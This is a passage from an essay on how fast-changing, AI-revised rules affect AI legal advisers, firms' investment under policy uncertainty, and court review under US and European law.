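The models had learned the old law. When shown a provision and asked which statute it came from, they answered correctly at least 88 per cent of the time. A reminder to consider when the events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 13 per cent to about 50 per cent. That is encouraging because a reminder is easy to add, but half is still a poor score, and an ordinary person wouldn't know to add one.

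Both mistakes become more likely as the rules change more often. Suppose a housing dispute takes six months from the broken boiler to the hearing. If the rules change once a year, there is an even chance of a change during those six months. If they change every month, there will be about six changes, and the adviser has to choose among seven versions.

### What the newest models can do

These tests used models that are now out of date. In November 2026, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot reported in *NitiBench+* how 33 models, including some of the strongest now available, did on questions from Thai court decisions. They graded each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai bar examiners' scale, which gives an answer with the wrong verdict at most 4.

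Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 7.78 when it could search the law in force at the time of each case. From memory alone, it scored 7.40 and invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. A weaker model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53 per cent of its citations. So the best models rarely invent law, but a cheap or badly chosen model may still do so.

A model can't have memorized a rule that changed this morning, so search matters more for fast-changing law than these scores suggest. The Thai search tool also did the hardest part for the models, which was filtering the statutes by date. It used an archive of 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections. Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of this kind, so Prior and colleagues had to rely on a privately run website. An AI adviser needs an archive of every version of the law at least as much as a court does.

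Using the wrong version of a law does damage. In one Thai case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law at the time didn't list sisters among the heirs. A later amendment added them. An AI model given the current text gave the sister the wrong answer, that she would get the money.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, either the old or the current text of the law. When an amendment had changed the rule, the models scored an average of 0.45 points lower with the current text than with the old one. When it had changed only the wording, their average score was the same with either text. Even when the rule had changed, the models still mostly cited the right section numbers. Someone who looked up the section to check an answer would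 find that it existed and covered the right subject, and might easily miss that the answer relied on the wrong year's text.

AI can make published law much easier to find, but officials still have to publish it on time and describe it honestly. Under the urgent procedure in 2020, a rule could take effect before the government had published it and software could read it. An AI adviser that relied on the government's guidance would have repeated the guidance's mistakes about daily exercise.

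### Who gets good advice

People also have to give the adviser the right facts. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) put situations from 65 court cases to 23 chatbots and classed 58 per cent of the responses as legal advice that only lawyers may give. Four attorneys who each reviewed ten conversations for the study worried more about chatbots that advised people without asking for essential facts than about invented citations. In immigration cases, some of the advice could have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them.

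In one example from the audit, a person who shouted "I resign" at a manager asks whether it counts. GPT-5.5 Pro began its answer by assuming that the person was in California. When rules change often, a chatbot can make the same kind of assumption about dates. Prior and colleagues' questions state when everything happened, but a real tenant is more likely to write that the landlord gave notice "a while ago", and a good lawyer would then ask for the date.

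Few people seem to check the legal advice they get from AI. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for real legal problems. A minority compared several models or asked other users to review the advice before acting on it. Most accounts didn't mention any checking. Some people may have checked without saying so, and Reddit users aren't typical of the public, but it isn't surprising that people without legal training trust an answer that is fluent and sounds like a lawyer's. The researchers add that specialised legal systems are still largely restricted to professionals, which leaves everyone else with general chatbots.

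A much cheaper model can do nearly as well as an expensive one. In the Thai test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.55 at about $1.74 per question, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.28 at 13 cents, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.39 at 2.4 cents. A shopkeeper who checked 20 rules every week would pay about $1,800 a year for the first model, $140 for the second and $25 for the third. Most shopkeepers could afford the second. But Claude Haiku 5.5 cost the same as the DeepSeek model and scored only 4.62, and a shopkeeper can't easily tell which cheap model is better.

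It's still unclear whether people with an AI adviser are better off than people with no help. Escher and colleagues report that the number of people bringing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen by more than half since ChatGPT appeared, and cite evidence that litigants who draft their documents with AI do worse in court. Those litigants may have had weaker cases to begin with, and some would otherwise never have gone to court.

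If a government wants to revise its rules often, it could provide the adviser itself, give it a complete archive of dated rule texts, and set it up to ask users when the relevant events happened. Answering ten million questions would cost about $1.3 million at GPT-6.1 Sol's price. But the bookkeeper who thinks she has 13 weeks has no reason to ask, so the adviser would also need a record of who she is to warn her before the rule changed.

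## What unstable rules cost firms and investors

Even an adviser who has read every version of the rules can't tell a firm which rules will apply in five years. Economists call it policy uncertainty when firms and households don't know which rules will apply in future. Most research on its costs concerns tariffs, elections and budget fights rather than rules that an AI system revises. But AI-revised rules should impose costs in much the same way, because a firm deciding whether to build a plant cares more about how long a rule will last than about who drafted it.

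### Why firms wait

Suppose a firm can build a plant for 100 and can't recover the money afterwards. The government will settle an emissions rule in a year. The plant's future income, valued on the day the firm builds it, is 150 under a lenient rule and 60 under a strict one. The two rules are equally likely, and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

If the firm builds now, the plant will be worth 105 on average, so the firm gains 5. If it waits a year, it will build only under the lenient rule, so it gains 50 half the time and nothing the other half. That averages 25 a year from now, worth 25 ÷ 1.1 = 22.7 today. Waiting is better by 17.7, so the firm holds off on a project that would make money on average.

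Nearly all of that advantage comes from not having built the plant if the rule turns out to be strict. If the lenient rule made the plant worth 170, building now would gain 15 and waiting would gain 31.8, so the firm would still wait. But if the strict rule left the plant worth 96 instead of 60, building now would gain 23, slightly more than waiting, so the firm would build now. A lawmaker who wants the plant built should limit how strict the rule can become, because the chance of a very lenient rule does little to make the firm build sooner.

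*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) traces this reasoning to a 1983 paper by the economist Ben Bernanke. It applies to any decision that is costly to undo, including hiring people who would be expensive to dismiss. Uncertainty can also make households spend less as a precaution and lenders charge more. In some older models, a firm may instead gain from changing rules if it can easily expand under good ones and shrink under bad ones, but few owners of a chemical plant can do this.

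Once the doubt clears, firms usually catch up on the investment they put off. In the example, under the lenient rule, the plant would still be built, a year late. But if a government lets AI revise the rule every year, a firm that waits a year will learn only that year's rule and face the same gamble again. Since waiting doesn't resolve the doubt, the firm has to build anyway, give up, or choose equipment that doesn't need to last.

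The third choice has a cost that is easy to miss, because production continues and no project is cancelled. Suppose a durable machine costs 100 and lasts ten years, while a flimsier one costs 15 and lasts one. Under stable rules the durable machine costs 10 a year, so the firm buys it. But suppose each year after the first brings a 20 per cent chance that a revision makes the durable machine illegal. It then stays usable for about 4.5 years on average and costs about 22 per usable year. Buying a flimsy machine every year is now cheaper, but the firm pays 50 per cent more for equipment than it would under stable rules.

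### Measuring doubt in newspapers

Baker and colleagues measured policy uncertainty by counting newspaper articles, since it can't be observed directly. For each month from 1985, they searched ten leading American papers for articles that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation", "Congress" or "White House". They adjusted for how many articles each paper published and scaled the index to average 100 between 1985 and 2009. To check the automated search, students read 12,000 articles, and an index based on their judgments moved closely with the automated one.

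Political drama alone does not raise the index much. The American government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 produced more than 8,000 articles, but only 1 per cent of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, so the index hardly moved. It rose sharply around close presidential elections, the two Gulf Wars and the 2011 dispute over the government's debt ceiling.

Baker and colleagues then compared firms that depend heavily on government purchases with firms that don't. The index rose by 135 per cent between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government, their estimates imply that a rise of that size would lower the investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median firm's 4.2 per cent. It would also lower annual employment growth by 4.6 percentage points, compared with the average firm's growth of 3.4 per cent a year over the period.

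Most of this evidence is about government budgets, and uncertainty over next year's defence spending is not much like uncertainty over next month's hygiene code. The results for health care and finance are more relevant to changing rules. Firms in those two industries invested less when newspapers carried more articles about uncertainty in health policy or financial regulation. Banks and insurers sell almost nothing to the federal government, so changes in regulation are the likelier explanation for the effect on them. But Baker and colleagues found no clear effect of this industry-specific uncertainty on employment.

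In the American economy as a whole, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded falls of about 6 per cent in investment, 1.1 per cent in industrial production and 0.35 per cent in employment. Data from 12 countries gave similar results. It is hard to know how much of this the uncertainty caused, because a weakening economy also makes policy harder to predict. When Baker and colleagues added a survey of consumer confidence and gave it priority in their model, the estimated effect on industrial production fell by about half. They don't claim to have proved causation. The comparison between firms makes some causal effect likely, but the 6 per cent is better read as an upper estimate than as the effect of changing the rules.

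### A tariff that never came

US trade with China in the 1990s offers a cleaner case. Chinese goods entered the United States at ordinary tariffs, but the United States had to renew that treatment every year. Without renewal, tariffs would have risen to the far higher levels set by the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. The threat ended after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and the United States made the ordinary treatment permanent.

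*Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) finds that the reduced threat of a trade war can account for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. A Chinese furniture maker, for example, would have had to spend money to enter the American market before it sold anything there, and a Smoot-Hawley tariff could have wiped out that investment. Handley and Limão estimate that the added certainty was worth as much to American consumers as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

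These figures depend on a model of how firms decide to enter a market, so another model could give a different share. The United States never imposed the higher tariff, but the possibility that it would do so at the next renewal held back trade for years. A government that gives a machine wide power to revise a rule could impose a similar cost even if the machine rarely revised it.

### Italy's surplus of laws

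Italy's parliament began passing law faster when the country's politics became much less stable. One party led every government for four decades after the Second World War, but that arrangement collapsed with the end of the Cold War. In *From Weber to Kafka*, Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021) processed 75,865 laws from 1948 to 2016, about 100 million words. They found that parliament passed an average of 261,000 words of law every quarter under the old system and 475,000 under the new one.

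The laws also became harder to read. Sentences grew about a fifth longer, and references to other laws rose from an average of about 6 per thousand words to about 12. After an earthquake hit the city of L'Aquila in 2009, the authorities issued five special laws, 73 prime-ministerial decrees and 720 municipal regulations in four years, according to an Italian journalist quoted by Gratton and colleagues. In a separate survey of 1,688 officials, 57 per cent said that too many changes to the law on the same matter were among the main things slowing them down.

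Gratton and colleagues explain the surge through politicians' incentives. A politician who wants to look like a capable reformer can benefit from passing a useless reform, provided voters don't discover it is useless before the next election. Voters have less time to find out when parliaments are short, or when an overloaded civil service is slow to put reforms into practice. Weak politicians therefore pass more bad laws, which overload the civil service further. On this theory, even a brief burst of lawmaking can leave a country stuck with bad laws and an overloaded civil service.

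Their data on individual members of parliament fit the theory. In parliaments that ended early, less competent members introduced 18 per cent more bills and passed 30 per cent more laws. The researchers measured competence by what members could earn outside politics. This is crude, but bills from lower-rated members were also less likely to become law.

Germany also went through the end of the Cold War and the creation of the European single market, but its politics stayed stable, and Gratton and colleagues found no comparable break in its lawmaking. That makes it less likely that either event directly caused the Italian surge. But this compares only two countries, and the evidence that Italy's bureaucracy got worse is thin. An expert rating on a four-point scale fell from an average of 3.1 to 2.8, and a leading newspaper used the word "bureaucracy" on its front page more often.

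Some of the same economists studied investment, which none of the evidence above measures, in *The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws* (Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues, 2026). They measured legal uncertainty by how likely Italy's lower courts were to disagree with its supreme court, and found more disagreement over badly drafted laws. A reform that merged courts had moved some firms to a different court, which let the researchers compare firms facing more and less uncertainty. Firms facing more uncertainty invested less and grew more slowly. The researchers estimate that Italy's GDP would be about 5 per cent higher if its laws were as clear as its constitution. Il Sole 24 Ore reported this gap under the headline *So Italy loses almost 110 billion euro a year*.

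That figure measures the cost of ambiguity, not of change, and AI could reduce the first while increasing the second. A good drafting system would probably write shorter sentences than the Italian parliament does, which might recover some of the 5 per cent. But it would also remove the labour of drafting, one of the few limits on politicians who want to be seen reforming.

The Italian study also raises a problem for governments that, like the United Arab Emirates, plan to let data guide revision. When the effects of several reforms overlap, voters can't tell which reform worked, and software has the same difficulty. If a city changes its parking charges in March, its bus fares in April and its loading rules in May, and shop sales rise in June, monitoring won't easily show which change caused the rise. A system that revises a rule before the last revision has had time to work may learn very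 little from its data.

### The tariffs of 2025

The United States came close to testing fast revision in 2025, when it raised its average tariff to a level last seen in the 1940s and then changed the rates repeatedly as it negotiated with other countries. The Atlanta Fed's *Uncertainty over Trade Policy Will Cut Hiring and Investment, Say Business Execs* (2025) reports that executives surveyed that spring said policy uncertainty, mainly over tariffs, was lowering their hiring by 13 per cent and their investment by 16 per cent on average. The executives were stating intentions and had reason to complain, so these figures may be too high.

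Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Policy Sentiment and Corporate Investment*, used a language model to score how firms talked about tariffs in about 21,500 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. They then compared investment by firms that sounded worried with investment by a matched group that didn't. The two groups' investment had moved together before 2025, but during that year investment growth at the worried firms ran about 7.5 per cent lower. One executive reported delaying about $375 million of projects. In a model of the whole economy, the gap between the two groups implies that investment fell by about 5 per cent and GDP by about 1 per cent in the first year.

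This is stronger evidence than the survey, but it can't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the tariffs themselves. A furniture importer who pays 25 per cent more at the border has less money to invest even if the rate never changes again. Worried firms also didn't always plan to cut investment. Of those that mentioned any investment response, about two-thirds planned to spend more, perhaps because they had to find new suppliers.

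Beyer, Tong and Zhou (2026), in *Trade Policy Shocks and Corporate Valuations*, tried to separate the two effects by distinguishing firms' exposure to American trade from their sensitivity to uncertainty. They found that share prices fell most at firms that were high on both. The Cato Institute's *Trade Policy Uncertainty and Supply Chain Disruptions*, a brief on work by Gustavo de Souza and colleagues, reports that American firms reacted to the "Liberation Day" tariffs announced in April 2025 by buying from countries where tariffs were less uncertain. Few moved their purchases to American suppliers. Where negotiators later lowered a tariff, firms had already paid to switch suppliers, and the reversal did not refund what they had spent.

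The damage barely showed in national totals. *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues, 2026) argues that an investment boom hid it, and estimates that without the boom imports would have fallen by 10 per cent and economic activity by 0.7 per cent. Firms will invest under very unstable rules if the opportunity is big enough, but a government can't count on a boom happening when it revises its rules.

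The first increases in uncertainty may also do most of the harm. In the Boston Fed's *Effects of Tariff Uncertainty on the Outlook of Small and Medium-sized Businesses*, firms became much more optimistic when asked to imagine less uncertainty, but did not become as pessimistic when asked to imagine more. The researchers suggest that the effect may already have peaked by April 2025. If so, a government whose rules are already unpredictable would do little further harm by making them slightly more so, and could help firms a lot by making them modestly more stable.

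### Frequent change and unpredictable change

Most of the costs described so far arise because people cannot foresee rule changes, rather than because rules change often. Income-tax bands linked to inflation change every year, but almost nobody worries about them because the changes are predictable. Exporters worried a great deal about the tariff on Chinese goods through the 1990s, even though it did not change, because they could not be sure it would stay the same.

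Lee, Schoenherr and Starmans (2026), in *The Economics of Legal Uncertainty*, make the distinction exact. In their model, a producer may end up in a legal dispute and doesn't know which legal regime will govern it. Let *q* be the chance that a new regime replaces the current one, and let *F* and *C* be the shares of the disputed sum that the producer expects under the future and current regimes. The risk that comes from the possible switch is then

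*q*(1 − *q*)(*F* − *C*)².

If the two shares differ by 20 percentage points and the switch has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the expression gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100. The result falls to 36 when the chance is 90 per cent, and to zero when the switch is certain. A change that everyone knows is coming therefore adds no risk of this kind, however large it is. Complying may still be expensive, but the firm can plan for the expense.

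The full formula has two more terms, for how unpredictable the outcome is under each regime. A change that is certain to happen can therefore still increase risk if nobody knows how the new regime will work. Lee and colleagues found this in South Korea, where bankruptcy judges usually serve a single two-year term. Lenders know well in advance roughly when a judge will leave, but not whether the next one will favour debtors or creditors. Lending fell as the replacement came closer. For a firm certain to go bankrupt, a typical rise in this uncertainty (one standard deviation) cut loan volume by 4.63 per cent. The effect was concentrated among firms at high risk of default, as one would expect, since a healthy firm has little reason to care who the bankruptcy judge is.

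The Korean courts assign cases at random and rotate judges on a fixed schedule, so a weak economy can't easily explain the result. The result is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than the newspaper index, though about a much narrower matter. It also suggests that fixed starting dates for new rules don't remove all the uncertainty, because a firm that knows a revision will arrive on 6 April, but not what it will require, is in the same position as the lenders.

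Lenders became surer of how a new judge would rule as the judge decided more cases. People likewise learn what a new rule means in practice from the first few disputes over it. If an AI rewrites the rule every month, they have to start learning again each time. In a summary for the Oxford Law Blogs (2023), Lee and colleagues say their findings imply that frequent changes in the law depress economic activity. That seems right for changes whose content or effect is hard to foresee, but it doesn't follow for predictable changes, such as adjustments to tax bands.

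A revision can even reduce uncertainty. *Policy Whiplash* (Shepherd, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, finds that the tariff revisions of summer 2025 made firms and investors less uncertain, although tariffs remained far above their level at the start of the year. The thesis is a minor source, but its finding is plausible because, after months of threats, an importer can plan around an announced rate of 15 per cent.

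Firms can also get used to volatility. The ICC's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment*, from an international business lobby, reports that investment in China held up comparatively well in 2025 because firms there had adapted to unsettled policy since 2018. Adapting also costs money, such as when a firm keeps a second supplier or buys a machine that lasts only a year.

On this evidence, a dynamic rule with a simple formula should be fairly cheap for firms even if its output changes often. Until somebody publishes the draft, firms can't predict an amendment the way they can predict a formula's output. A stream of AI-drafted amendments could therefore cost them more than a formula that recalculates every day.

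### What outdated rules cost

Rules that stay the same also cost money when conditions change. In 1972 the United States required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Fifty years later the threshold was the same, though prices had risen about sevenfold. The reporting burden had grown every year, as a rule written for very large sums came to cover transactions such as the sale of a used car.

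Good measurements of this kind of cost are scarce. The closest large study, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni's *More Laws, More Growth?* (2023), is about adding law where there was little, and its results favour more legislation. The researchers used software to count legal provisions in American state statutes from 1965 to 2012. Because richer states might simply pass more laws, they concentrated on laws that states seemed to borrow from one another. If many states begin legislating on franchise contracts, for example, a state with little law on the subject is likely to copy them, however its own economy is doing.

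They found that 10 per cent more of this borrowed legislation raised a state's growth by about 0.15 percentage points, compared with average growth of 3.1 per cent. The gain was larger where existing law had more gaps, where the local economy was more uncertain, and in industries that depend on custom-made inputs. A firm that makes a part for only one buyer has a lot to lose if the law doesn't settle who pays when the order falls through.

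The biggest effect came from contingent provisions, which specify in advance what happens if an event occurs. For these, 10 per cent more text was associated with about 0.6 points of extra growth. An example is "If the river rises above four metres, the port closes and tenants owe no rent for those days." Such a provision lets the law respond to events without anyone rewriting it, and the tenant can read it before signing the lease. Dynamic rules work in much the same way, so this is probably the best economic evidence for them.

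The study offers less evidence about revision. By a rough keyword count, amendments and repeals made up only about 4 per cent of the text, so the gains came mostly from filling gaps rather than updating old rules. States also tend to copy laws that have worked elsewhere. An AI that invents a new clause every week has no such record to draw on unless it waits for results from another place that has tried the clause.

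Other results point in the opposite direction. Ash and colleagues cite work showing that American growth was slower when federal regulations ran to more pages. They also cite the Italian study, which shares an author with theirs. In VoxEU's *Regulation and economic growth*, the same team suggests that more law may only add complexity where institutions are weak and unaccountable. It isn't surprising that the results differ, since American states were borrowing tested laws while Italian politicians were passing reforms for show.

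### How often should a rule change?

If revising a rule is costly and leaving it unchanged is costly too, some interval between revisions should minimize the total cost. A simple model can illustrate how AI would change that interval. The numbers are invented, and none of the economists above proposed the model.

Suppose each revision costs *c*, which includes both the drafting and whatever people spend on adapting. A newly revised rule fits the world perfectly, and after that the losses from misfit build up at a steady rate *a*. After *t* years, the outdated rule is costing society *a* × *t* a year. If lawmakers revise the rule every *T* years, the misfit adds up to *aT*²/2 over each interval. Dividing by *T* gives the average cost per year:

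*c*/*T* + *aT*/2.

The first part falls as the interval gets longer, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when *c*/*T*² = *a*/2, so the best revision interval is

*T* = √(2*c*/*a*).

In this example, a rule binds 100,000 people, and the yearly cost of misfit grows by 12 million for each year the rule goes unrevised. Drafting a revision costs 1 million, and each person pays 50 to adapt, for instance by reading the new text and changing a form. Each revision therefore costs 6 million, and the best interval between revisions is √(12/12), or one year. The table shows what happens as drafting and adapting get cheaper.

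| Drafting | Adapting, per person | Cost of one revision | Best revision interval | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 6 million | 1 year | 12 million |
| Free | 50 | 5 million | 11 months | 11 million |
| 1 million | 2 | 1.2 million | 163 days | 5.4 million |
| Free | 2 | 0.2 million | 67 days | 2.2 million |

Making drafting free would shorten the interval between revisions by only a month, because most of the cost of a revision falls on the people who have to adapt to it. Software that cut adaptation costs to 2 per person would shorten the interval much more. A government that wants to revise its rules more often should therefore help people adapt before it buys a faster drafting tool.

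The model also shows how a government could go badly wrong. Suppose AI cuts the cost of drafting to 10,000, people still pay 50 each to adapt, and the ministry counts only the costs to its own budget. It would then calculate that it should revise the rule about every 15 days. That would cost society 123 million a year, compared with 11 million at the best interval.

The most serious omission is reliance on the old rule. The 50 covers a form and an hour's reading, but not a van or a boiler that the new rule makes useless. Suppose each revision also destroys 20,000 worth of equipment at each of 1,000 firms, or 20 million in all. Even if drafting is free and adaptation costs 2 a person, the best interval between revisions grows from 67 days to about 22 months. Protecting those who relied on the old rule would reduce this loss, but someone would still bear the cost of protecting them.

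Even that adjustment understates the harm of fast revision, because it leaves out the investments firms don't make for fear that the rule will change. Under a rule that changes every 67 days, many of the 1,000 firms would never buy the equipment.

The model leaves out the difference between foreseeable and surprising revisions, which accounts for much of the cost in the studies of trade and lending. It also assumes that every revision fits perfectly, which wasn't true during the rebuilding of L'Aquila. Misfit doesn't always grow steadily either. A new virus can make a hygiene rule obsolete in a week, and the revised rule may then suit conditions for years, so a fixed interval between revisions would be too long at first and too short later.

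It also covers only one rule at a time. A small manufacturer might be subject to 100 rules. If lawmakers revised each one every 67 days, the manufacturer would face about 545 revisions a year, or more than two every working day, even if each ministry had chosen the best interval for its own rule.

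## Can courts and the public check rules that change quickly?

A small manufacturer facing two revisions every working day might ask a court to strike one down, but the judgment would probably come too late. If each version of a rule lasts 30 days and a challenge takes a year, the rule will change about twelve times before the court decides. Challenges can take that long. According to the Authors Guild, three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025 over the US government's cancellation of about 1,400 humanities grants. The judge ruled on 7 May 2026, 371 days later.

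Courts can act faster by issuing a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while the case continues. Grantees challenged new conditions on American teen pregnancy grants on 14 July 2026 (Education Week, 2026), and 36 days later a court granted part of the injunction they sought. That is quick for a court, but a rule that lasted only 30 days would already have expired.

### When the rule is gone before judgment

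American federal courts decide only live disputes. If a ruling can no longer do anything for the challenger, the case is moot and the court dismisses it.

A 2020 case about guns in New York City shows how changing a rule can end a legal challenge to it. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides New York State Rifle & Pistol Association* (2020) explains that a 2001 rule let licensed handgun owners take their guns to shooting ranges inside the city but almost nowhere else. Three residents and a gun owners' association sued in 2013. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the city and state changed the law to let owners travel more freely with their guns. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Scraps Gun Case After New York Changes Law* (2020) reports that the Court then held, six to three, that the challengers had received the "precise relief" they wanted.

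In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), the challengers objected that the new rule might still forbid them to stop for coffee on the way to a range. The Supreme Court left that question, and any claim for damages, to the lower courts, so seven years of litigation ended without its ruling on whether the old rule was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito complained in a dissent that the majority had let the city manipulate the Court's docket. A government that revised its rules every month could prevent such rulings without intending to.

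Several exceptions make this less likely. A defendant who drops a practice after being sued doesn't end the case unless the practice clearly won't return. In 1993 the Supreme Court heard a challenge to an ordinance that reserved some public contracts in Jacksonville, Florida, for minority-owned firms. The city had replaced the ordinance 22 days after the Court took the case, but the new one disadvantaged the challengers in the same basic way, so the case went on. On this reasoning, a court could keep hearing a challenge through twelve versions of a rule, provided the defect stayed recognisably the same. A secret formula would probably meet that condition, but an exemption that a machine reworded every month might not.

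Courts also hear disputes that end too soon to be litigated but are likely to recur for the same person. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short, so 30 days would easily qualify. But a shop fined over the size of its sign under version 3 can't easily show that it will face the same dispute again if version 15 regulates only brightness.

Courts can also hear a claim for money after a rule has ended. In 2021 the Court held that even a claim for a token sum can keep a case from becoming moot. People can use such claims against a city, but the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute under which people usually challenge federal regulations, doesn't provide for damages. Mootness is therefore hardest on people who comply with federal rules. Someone fined by an agency can usually argue that the version in force at the time of the alleged violation was unlawful. But a firm that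 bought new equipment to obey the rule has no fine to contest, and usually no way to recover the cost from the agency.

Dynamic rules largely avoid the problem, because people can challenge the formula, which outlasts its results. Micro-directives are harder to challenge. A command to drive at 64 expires within minutes, so a challenger would need to contest the system that issues the commands. But the Supreme Court held in 1990 that people can challenge only specific agency actions, not the general way an agency runs a programme. The challenge would therefore require the decision to adopt the system to count as a specific action.

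### What American law asks of a revised rule

A federal agency that wants to revoke a regulation normally has to repeat notice and comment, with a new proposal, public comments and a final rule, and explain why it changed its mind, according to Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking*. The process typically takes a year, Government Executive (2025) reports. An agency that wanted a new version every month would therefore have about twelve proceedings open at once, and people would be commenting on changes to a text that the other eleven might alter first.

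For a dynamic rule, the agency could seek comments on the formula once. It would have to publish more than the formula's text, because, as Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* points out, agencies that use a computer model must explain its assumptions and method. If the model keeps learning from new data, it is unclear when a change to it becomes a new rule that needs its own comment period.

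A micro-directive raises the question of whether the person affected should get a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver landowners were entitled to one over a street-paving charge that the city had set for each plot. In 1915 it held that nobody was entitled to one when Colorado raised the valuation of all Denver property by 40 per cent. People affected by a general measure can organise politically, which is harder for someone singled out because they have few allies. A speed limit based on one driver's record is more like the paving charge, while a limit for everyone on a wet road is more like the 40 per cent increase.

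Casey and Niblett defend micro-directives on the ground that the legislation stays constant while the commands change. *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, gives another reason to doubt this defence. It argues that publicity, clarity, prospectivity and stability should apply to whatever law directly binds people, which in American government is usually an agency's regulations rather than the broad statute behind them. By the same reasoning, the command on the dashboard has to meet those requirements, even if the legislature never changes its goal.

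American law also requires agencies to give reasons. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, stopped tolerating isolated swear words on air. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). It held that an agency needn't prove its new policy is better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The agency must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

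*DHS v. Regents* (2020) applied this to a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The Court accepted that the government could end the programme, but found that it hadn't considered how people had relied on the programme, for example by starting degrees and businesses. The Court also disregarded reasons that the department supplied nine months after its decision. So an agency must consider reliance, but if it weighs the losses properly, it can still impose them.

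A language model can write a page about reliance for every amendment in seconds, so the requirement will do little to slow revision if judges only check that the page exists. Monthly amendments become much harder to defend if judges ask whether an official actually weighed the losses to people who relied on the old rule.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) summarises the vagueness doctrine as requiring rules to be clear enough to guide people and prevent arbitrary enforcement. The broadcasters in *Fox* won when they returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, because the commission had applied its 2004 policy to earlier broadcasts without fair notice that a brief expletive or moment of nudity could break the rules. An agency may therefore be free to change its policy but still lose in court when it applies the change to past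 conduct.

AI drafting might make rules less vague. In a study by He and colleagues, AI revised ambiguous rules, and a panel of models applied them to 5,000 scenarios. The models agreed more often after the revisions. But these rules were principles for governing chatbots, not laws, and people may not find a rule clear just because several models read it the same way.

### What European law asks

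European courts have developed similar requirements, and one European checklist explicitly covers stability. Legal certainty, a general principle of European Union law, requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their rights and duties. The related principle of legitimate expectations protects people who acted on an authority's assurances.

In 1979 a Dutch farmer named Mulder agreed to stop selling milk for five years in return for a European payment. When he could start again in 1984, new rules based each farmer's quota on sales in 1983, when he had sold none. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1988 that the rules breached his legitimate expectations, because the authorities had encouraged him to stop.

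Ordinary traders usually get less protection. The same court has repeatedly held that they can't expect existing rules to continue in fields that need constant adjustment, such as farm markets. This limits how far the principle can restrain fast revision. The more often an AI system changes a rule, the less anyone can legitimately expect it to last, so a government could reduce what it owes people by getting them used to change. American reliance doctrine has much the same weakness.

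The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to restrict many rights only by measures "prescribed by law". *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979) arose after English courts stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. The European Court of Human Rights held that people must be able to find the law and foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with advice if necessary. It also held that law must "keep pace with changing circumstances". The court found that the ban was prescribed by law but wasn't necessary in a democratic society, so the newspaper won.

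An AI adviser with an archive of rules and their dates could plausibly give the advice the court had in mind, at least about the rule in force today. The English ban ended in 1976, but the court still ruled on it in 1979. Replacing a rule is therefore less likely to end a case in that court than in an American one. But applicants must normally go through their national courts first, which can take years.

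The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a rule-of-law checklist in 2016. Under the checklist, laws are stable if they change only with fair warning. The Commission accepts that law must adapt, but calls for public debate and notice before a change. It sets no numerical limit on changes, which Fuller thought no sensible constitution would contain. The checklist isn't binding, though courts sometimes cite it.

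The table gives what each test would probably demand of the three kinds of changing rule.

| Test | AI-drafted amendment | Dynamic rule | Micro-directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment (US) | A comment period for each amendment | A comment period for the formula and for later changes to it | A comment period for the system; perhaps a hearing if a command depends on one person's record |
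| Reasoned explanation (US) | The agency's reasons, given at the time | Reasons for the formula and its data | Reasons for the system, and a record of why it issued each command |
| Reliance (US) | Attention to what people spent under the last version | Attention to losses when the formula changes | Attention to losses when the goal or limits change |
| Vagueness (US) | Clear text, applied only to later conduct | A result people can find before they act | A clear command that arrives in time to obey |
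| Legal certainty (EU) | A precise text and starting date | A formula whose effects people can roughly predict | Published limits on what the machine may command |
| Legitimate expectations (EU) | Transitional terms for people who acted on an official assurance | Respect for any promised formula or cap | Respect for any promised immunity for those who obey |
| Foreseeability (European Convention) | A text people can find and understand, with advice | A formula an adviser can apply | Published rules on when and how the machine may issue commands |
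| Venice Commission checklist | Debate and fair warning before each change | Debate and fair warning before the formula changes | Debate and fair warning before the goal or limits change |

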